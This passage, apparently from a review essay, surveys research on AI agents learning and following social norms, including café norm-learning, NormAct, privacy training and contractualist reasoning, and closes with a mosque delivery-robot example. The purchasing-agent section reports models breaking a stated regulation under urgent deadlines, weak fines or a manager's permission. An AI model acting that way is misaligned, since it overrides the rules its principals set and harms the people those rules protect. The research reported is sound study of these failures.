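| Norm Judgment | Say whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
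| Action + Judgment | Both of the previous two | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model became much better at every exercise, even with unseen norms, but very little of this carried over to the café. The best result, 13.7%, was only seven successes in 51 runs (three for each of 17 norms), compared with none before training.

Li and colleagues suggest that practising both tasks works better than practising either alone because the model has to apply the norm to other agents as well as to itself. This is plausible, but the comparison wasn't quite even. For every task except Norm Judgment, they first trained the model on successful runs in which the newcomer broke no norms. Norm Judgment was also the only task that left the model's café scores unchanged. Some of the combined task's gain may therefore have come from the extra training.

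Training also did not fix the main weakness, which was that the model barely changed its guess when it saw another agent get a cross or behave acceptably. A larger model might benefit more from the same exercises, but Li and colleagues did not try one.

The exercises may also have left out the hardest part of learning a norm. For two of them, Norm Selection and Norm Judgment, Li and colleagues used only moments from step 50 onwards, when the history usually contained enough evidence to identify the norm, and each exercise asked for a single answer. A newcomer in the café starts with no evidence and has to keep a guess in mind for 200 steps, notice when somebody's behaviour contradicts that guess, and abandon it before getting a cross.

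## Applying familiar norms without being told

Waiting your turn, washing the bowl you ate from and staying out of other people's bedrooms are familiar norms that nobody needs 200 steps in a café to learn. Language models can state such norms when asked, but they are much worse at following them while running an errand.

### Polite and rude ways to the same goal

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, built 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can reach an ordinary goal politely or rudely. In one, the agent has to get to a bin across the road and can use the crosswalk or walk straight over. In another, it is looking for a friend's ball, which lies in someone's bedroom. There are eleven such tasks, with 50 scenes each. A trial runs as follows:

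1. The model gets a first-person picture, a copy with numbered objects, the goal, and a list of possible actions, such as speaking to someone or picking something up. The picture shows what makes the norm relevant, but the instructions don't mention the norm.
2. The model writes a plan, the simulator carries it out, and the model sees the result. It has at most three rounds and stops earlier if it thinks it has finished.
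3. Scoring rules check the actions separately for the goal and the norm. Polite intentions earn nothing unless the model acts on them.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention the norm, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In nearly half of these trials (779 of 1,650), the model reached the goal but broke the norm in the process.

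| Instructions | Norm followed | Norm and goal both achieved | Trials that failed because the model missed the norm | Trials that failed because it gave up one aim for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 24.7% | 20.3% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
| Goal and a broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules" | 43.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| Goal and the rule itself | 63.8% | 50.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

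A reminder to follow traffic rules contains no information about crosswalks. Models that improved after reading it must already have known what to do.

The last two columns are rough, because a language model assigned the causes of failure and a human checker agreed with it on 97 of 120. They still suggest that stating a rule can lead the model to follow it but neglect the errand. In one task, the model had to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the model both followed the rule and finished the errand fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. Compliance with the queueing norm was low throughout, at only 32% even when the models were told not to cut in line.

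Without a hint, no model ever put the mop back after cleaning the floor or washed the bowl after eating. Both norms require another action after the goal is complete, so a model that stops on reaching its goal will always fail. This is still bad manners, but it is a different fault from pushing past someone, and a general instruction to leave things as the agent found them might correct it. Some scoring rules are also stricter than ordinary manners. An agent that asks its host for a drink and takes the one it is offered is still marked as breaking the norm about other people's belongings.

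### Why describing the scene helped more than a database

Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help. One was NormBank, a database of more than 150,000 entries that each describe a behaviour in a setting and label it expected, normal or taboo. A program searched NormBank using the goal, the location and the visible objects, and added the five best matches to the instructions. Another kind of help was a short, human-written description of the relevant part of the scene, which did not state the norm.

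| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five NormBank entries | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A cue from a trained generator | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The database mostly supplied general knowledge that the model already had but had not connected to the picture. In the road scene, the model tended to use the marked crossing between the agent and the bin once the description mentioned it.

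The comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody checked whether the five database entries suited the scene. The database might have helped more if the search had found better entries. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew which norm was at stake and chose their facts accordingly. Most of the task is picking two relevant facts out of a cluttered room, and they had already done that for the model. One description came close to giving the answer away, because it included the instruction to "consider whether you should enter although the bedroom door is open".

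The cue generator, NormPredictor, tries to automate this step. Zhao and colleagues made it in three stages:

1. An image generator produced 1,100 first-person pictures, 100 for each of the eleven tasks.
2. GPT-5.4, which was given the goal and the norm for each picture, wrote two sentences describing the scene and the norm in it. People screened the results.
3. A small model with about 2 billion parameters learned to write such sentences from the picture alone.

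In the test, the small model received a new picture and the goal, wrote a cue, and passed it to Gemini 3 Pro. The small model's cues named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, with rates ranging from 34% for queues to 100% for giving an elderly person priority.

This more than doubled Gemini's compliance, but the generator had trained on the same eleven kinds of task. It could succeed by recognising which of the eleven it faced, whereas a care home has far more than eleven norms. When the generator wrote cues without the picture, compliance fell to 36.7%. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator uses the picture, but all its training examples included one, so it may have performed badly only because the input was unfamiliar.

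### Breaking a rule that is in the instructions

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) wrote the rule into the agent's instructions, so the agent did not have to notice it for itself. The rule was a regulation rather than an unspoken norm, but fines, deadlines and the conduct of others also put pressure on norms.

Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down and deliveries quick. An employee asked for toner cartridges. The cheapest seller charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified seller charged $5,200. A regulation covered purchases above $1,000. Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the regulation and the information about fines in the instructions, and ran each combination 25 times. Across all combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for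 the best.

When the instructions stated the regulation as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Other conditions changed this:

| Change | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|
| A neutral statement that the regulation exists replaces the command | Grok 4.1 Fast falls from 100% to 60%, Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 32% |
| The command comes with a small, unlikely fine | Gemini 3 Flash falls from 100% to 34%, while five models still comply every time |
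| With the neutral wording and the small fine, the agent learns that another company was fined | Grok rises from 8% to 92% |
| With the same wording and fine, the employee mentions an urgent deadline | Every model falls to 9% or below |

The certified seller cost $2,400 more, the same amount as the small fine. Even if the fine had been certain, it would only have cancelled the saving, and it was unlikely, so a model that treated the fine as a price would break the rule. People can react in the same way. In a study of daycare centres, parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. Sanctions help an agent learn a norm, but a developer who tells the agent how weak the sanctions are may give it a reason to break the norm.

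The conduct of others did less to reduce compliance than to increase it. News that another company had escaped an audit clearly reduced compliance in only two models. Permission from a manager reduced it much more, to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine.

Okamoto and colleagues also added an instruction to follow all laws "regardless of user request". With the deadline in place, this restored full compliance in one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, while three others stayed at 0% compliance. Asking a model to double-check often led it to correct a violation and seldom led it to abandon a compliant choice.

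About 96% of the violations came with reasoning that mentioned the regulation, so the models had rarely overlooked it. Some of the drop under neutral wording may be due to missing information rather than disregard for the regulation, because the sentence that Okamoto and colleagues quote states only that a regulation covers such purchases, not that the seller needs a certificate. With 25 runs, each percentage is also uncertain by about ten points either way.

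### What collections of written norms can supply

The oldest way for developers to prepare a model for norms that people already know is to write the norms down. Social Chemistry, from 2020, collects short rules of thumb about everyday situations, and NormBank ties each norm to a setting. Newer collections compare countries. *NormViz* (2026) contains pictures from 16 countries, most in the Global South. *Whose Norms?* (2026) has 318,720 test items that vary the age and sex of the people involved and whether they come from the same country.

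That number includes 48 versions of each scenario, so there are only 6,640 distinct scenarios. *Whose Norms?*, *NormViz* and two of the training projects described below all draw, directly or indirectly, on an earlier collection called NormAd. A mistake about a country in NormAd can therefore reappear in all four, so their agreement about that country's norms is not independent evidence that they are right.

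A collection of norms can supply the content of a norm but not the judgment that it applies now. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness that *NormAct* did, using a text-only test. A small model answered questions that raised local customs or laws, and its answers reflected at least one relevant norm 52.4% of the time. When the model was given three norms retrieved from a collection, the rate fell slightly, to about 50%.

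Zhang and colleagues trained one model to write out the relevant norm, which another model read before answering. Each training norm could appear in a scene where nobody had acted yet, one where somebody followed it, and one where somebody broke it. The norm-writing model had to produce the same norm for all of them, so that it learned to separate what people do from what others expect. With its help, the answering model's responses reflected a relevant norm 76.8% of the time. Training the answering model directly on good answers achieved only 58.8% and made it worse at multiple-choice questions about social norms.

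The special training may not be necessary, though. When people graded answers to 50 of the questions, an untrained norm-writer shown three examples scored 75% and the trained one scored 73%. Claude Opus 5.5, also without special training, scored 84.3% on the full set. A strong model seems to need a prompt to state the norm more than it needs training on norms, which fits the effect of the reminders in *NormAct*.

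### Training on judgments and principles

Another route is to train on examples of better and worse conduct. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, turned 1,636 norms into 4,192 situations from 19 cultures, without stating the norm in any of them. Several models answered, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which could see the norm, graded the answers from 1 to 5. A reward model then learned to give each answer a score r. For a better answer A and a worse answer B, training raises the probability

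P(A is better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A one-point lead in r corresponds to 73%. A second model then practised answering, using the reward model's scores as feedback. The average grade of a small model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 3.27 to 3.69, and to 3.86 with an extra reward for relying on the right norm. The gains were smaller on a separate test, where its score rose from 56.2 to 57.6 out of 100, and to 60.3 with the extra reward. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, did not improve on that test.

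This training can teach an agent the grader's sense of what is appropriate in situations no written rule covers. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with each other. But it graded both the training and the main test, so some of the improvement may come from the agent learning to match its grading.

A developer's written principles are broader still. In one common method, a model answers, criticises its answer against the principles and rewrites it, and is then trained on the rewritten answers. Principles give guidance where no example fits, and outsiders can read them. Edelman and colleagues object that the wording is too open to interpretation. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to be helpful doesn't determine whether a model should supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas behind them. If the developer adds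 a principle about safety after something goes wrong, nobody can predict how it will interact with the others.

This is an argument, not a measured result, but the purchasing experiment gives it some support. Developers' descriptions of how they trained their models did not predict compliance, and models described as aligned for safety were near both ends of the compliance range.

### Training on what to share with whom

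Training on norms has gone furthest in privacy. Under the theory of contextual integrity, sharing information is appropriate if it suits the people and the setting. For example, an assistant that books a medical appointment should pass on the relevant history but not unnecessary details of the patient's insurance.

*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, 2025) trained models on about 700 artificial examples, each containing some details that the answer needed and others that it should withhold. A program rewarded the model for including the needed details and leaving out the others. According to Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, this cut one model's leak rate on a separate test from 50.3% to 33.7% without making it less helpful, but another model, Llama-3.1-8B, did not improve.

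A fixed list of forbidden details misses much of what people care about, so for *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge pairs of messages an agent might send. The participants marked what each message leaked or left out and explained why. During training, a judge model read these comments before it compared the agent's new attempts.

| Model | Leaked something sensitive | Left out something needed | Did neither |
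|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Trained with a list of details | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| Trained with people's judgments | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5, no special training | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

Both kinds of training made the small model more discreet, partly by making it say less. The human judgments limited this side effect but didn't remove it. They also can't provide a single correct standard, since two annotators agreed on whether a message leaked something only 78.4% of the time. Learning when to mention a diagnosis also doesn't teach an agent other kinds of norms, such as how to behave in a queue.

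A single test may also understate the problem. According to an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks increased from one to 40, and to 25.1% when it ran the same prompt five times.

Microsoft also describes a method that needs no training. Before the agent acts, a checker makes it list who would send what to whom and decide whether to share each item. This cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32%. Like the scene descriptions in *NormAct*, the method puts the relevant facts into words before the model chooses.

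### Norms attached to the wrong people

A model that has learned many national norms may apply them to people they don't fit. In *SCOPEBENCH*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to classify 3,323 norms as either universal, such as the ban on torture, or specific to one of 49 countries. The models rarely mistook a local custom for a universal norm. They more often mistook universal norms for local ones, and GPT-4.1 labelled 70% of the universal norms as specific to some culture.

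Liang and colleagues found a different weakness when they asked about one country at a time. Llama 4 Maverick linked 33% of the local norms to at least one wrong country. Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, since the test treats the taboo on standing chopsticks upright in rice as Chinese, but people in Japan observe it too. The researchers also gave the models false statements, such as one that presented a local custom as binding on everyone. Excluding one model that systematically refused the task, the models accepted the mistake or added a new one in 29% to 51% of cases. Six models that had classified over 97% of the norms correctly still made one of these errors in 40% to 42% of cases.

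A model can also apply a country's norm to someone it doesn't fit. In the opening example of *NORMCRAFT*, someone asks for advice on sunscreen, and the model that recognizes the local norm adds advice on clothing. The main score counts this as a success because the answer reflects the norm. But the person asked only about sunscreen, and may be a visitor or a resident who rejects the dress code. If a test rewards every mention of a local norm, models will learn from it to stereotype. The test should also count how often a model brings up a custom that is irrelevant to the request.

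### Reasoning from what people would agree to

Even a norm that applies to the right people can fail to serve its purpose. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* gives the example of a town that bans noise after 10 pm. One New Year's Eve, all the neighbours who could hear a party have been invited and agreed to it. An agent that knows the ban exists to protect those neighbours has good reason to allow an exception.

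*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes that an agent choose among methods that take different amounts of effort. Applying the rule is the cheapest, and asking what would happen if everybody broke it takes more. The most expensive, short of asking the people themselves, is to simulate a negotiation among everyone affected. In one version, the agent looks for the option with the largest product of gains:

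Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Here Δu is how much better off each person is than without an agreement. An option that leaves someone with no gain scores zero, however much the others like it. The agent should simulate the negotiation only when the expected improvement is worth the time and computing it takes.

The paper tested this on 240 cases that an agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models that only applied rules did badly on these, while models that simulated a negotiation did almost perfectly but wrote the longest answers. Models that chose their own method fell in between on both accuracy and length. However, the authors decided the correct answers themselves, based on their theory. The experiment therefore shows that models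 can reason in this way, but it doesn't show whether the people in the cases would have agreed.

Edelman and colleagues apply the idea to a moderator that bans slurs and so silences members of a minority who have reclaimed one. These people probably would not have agreed to be excluded by a rule meant to protect them.

An agent can use imagined consent as an excuse to bend a norm. The purchasing agents already found reasons in a deadline or a small saving, and simulating a negotiation could give them better-sounding ones. An agent should therefore bend a norm only to benefit the people the norm protects, and should ask them whenever it can.

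### A delivery robot at Friday prayers

Suppose a wheeled robot is delivering food to a mosque for a meal after Friday prayers. It has been told to reach the kitchen by 1.30. The hall is full, so latecomers are praying in rows in the courtyard, and the shortest way to the kitchen passes in front of them.

*NormAct* suggests that the robot may well drive across, so its developer should have it write a description of any occupied space before entering, including what the people are doing and what its route would disturb. In this case, it should note the rows of people facing the same way, the silence, and the attendant standing by the gate.

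A language model can easily tell from these facts that the norm is not to pass in front of people who are praying. The norm is meant to spare them distraction, and a robot distracts them at least as much as a person would, so the norm applies to the robot too.

The robot also has to judge whether the norm is contested. Nothing suggests that the people praying want traffic in front of them, but some members of the congregation may object to separate entrances for men and women. The robot is neither a man nor a woman, so it needn't take a side on that and can use whichever door the attendant indicates. It should not guess the rules of this mosque from the country it is in.

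The robot can now compare its options with taking the food back. The points are invented.

| Option | Gain for the organiser | Gain for the worshippers | Gain for the delivery company | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the courtyard now | 5 | −3 | 4 | Ruled out, since the worshippers lose |
| Leave the boxes at the gate | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Wait until the prayer ends | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Ask, and use a side door | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |

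Asking is best, but the organiser may be praying too. The robot should stop outside the gate, turn off its sounds, send the organiser its question, and show the question to the attendant on its screen. If either directs it to a side door, it should go there. If nobody answers, it should wait until people get up. It should leave if the attendant waves it away, or if nobody has come for the food half an hour after the prayer.

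If waiting cost the company everything it earned from the delivery, the company's gain would be zero, and so would the product of the parties' gains. The robot would then leave the boxes at the gate, however much the congregation preferred it to wait. A developer should not give the company's small stake that much weight.

If the robot were carrying a defibrillator for someone who had collapsed in the courtyard, it should cross at once. The worshippers would surely agree to the interruption, and there would be no time to ask.

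When the robot is carrying lunch, a warning at 1.25 that it is about to be late is the thing most likely to change its decision. Urgency led all twelve purchasing agents to break the rules, and an extra instruction to obey them fully prevented this in only one agent. The company should therefore suspend the deadline automatically while the robot is waiting, so that the model does not have to weigh being late against the prayer.
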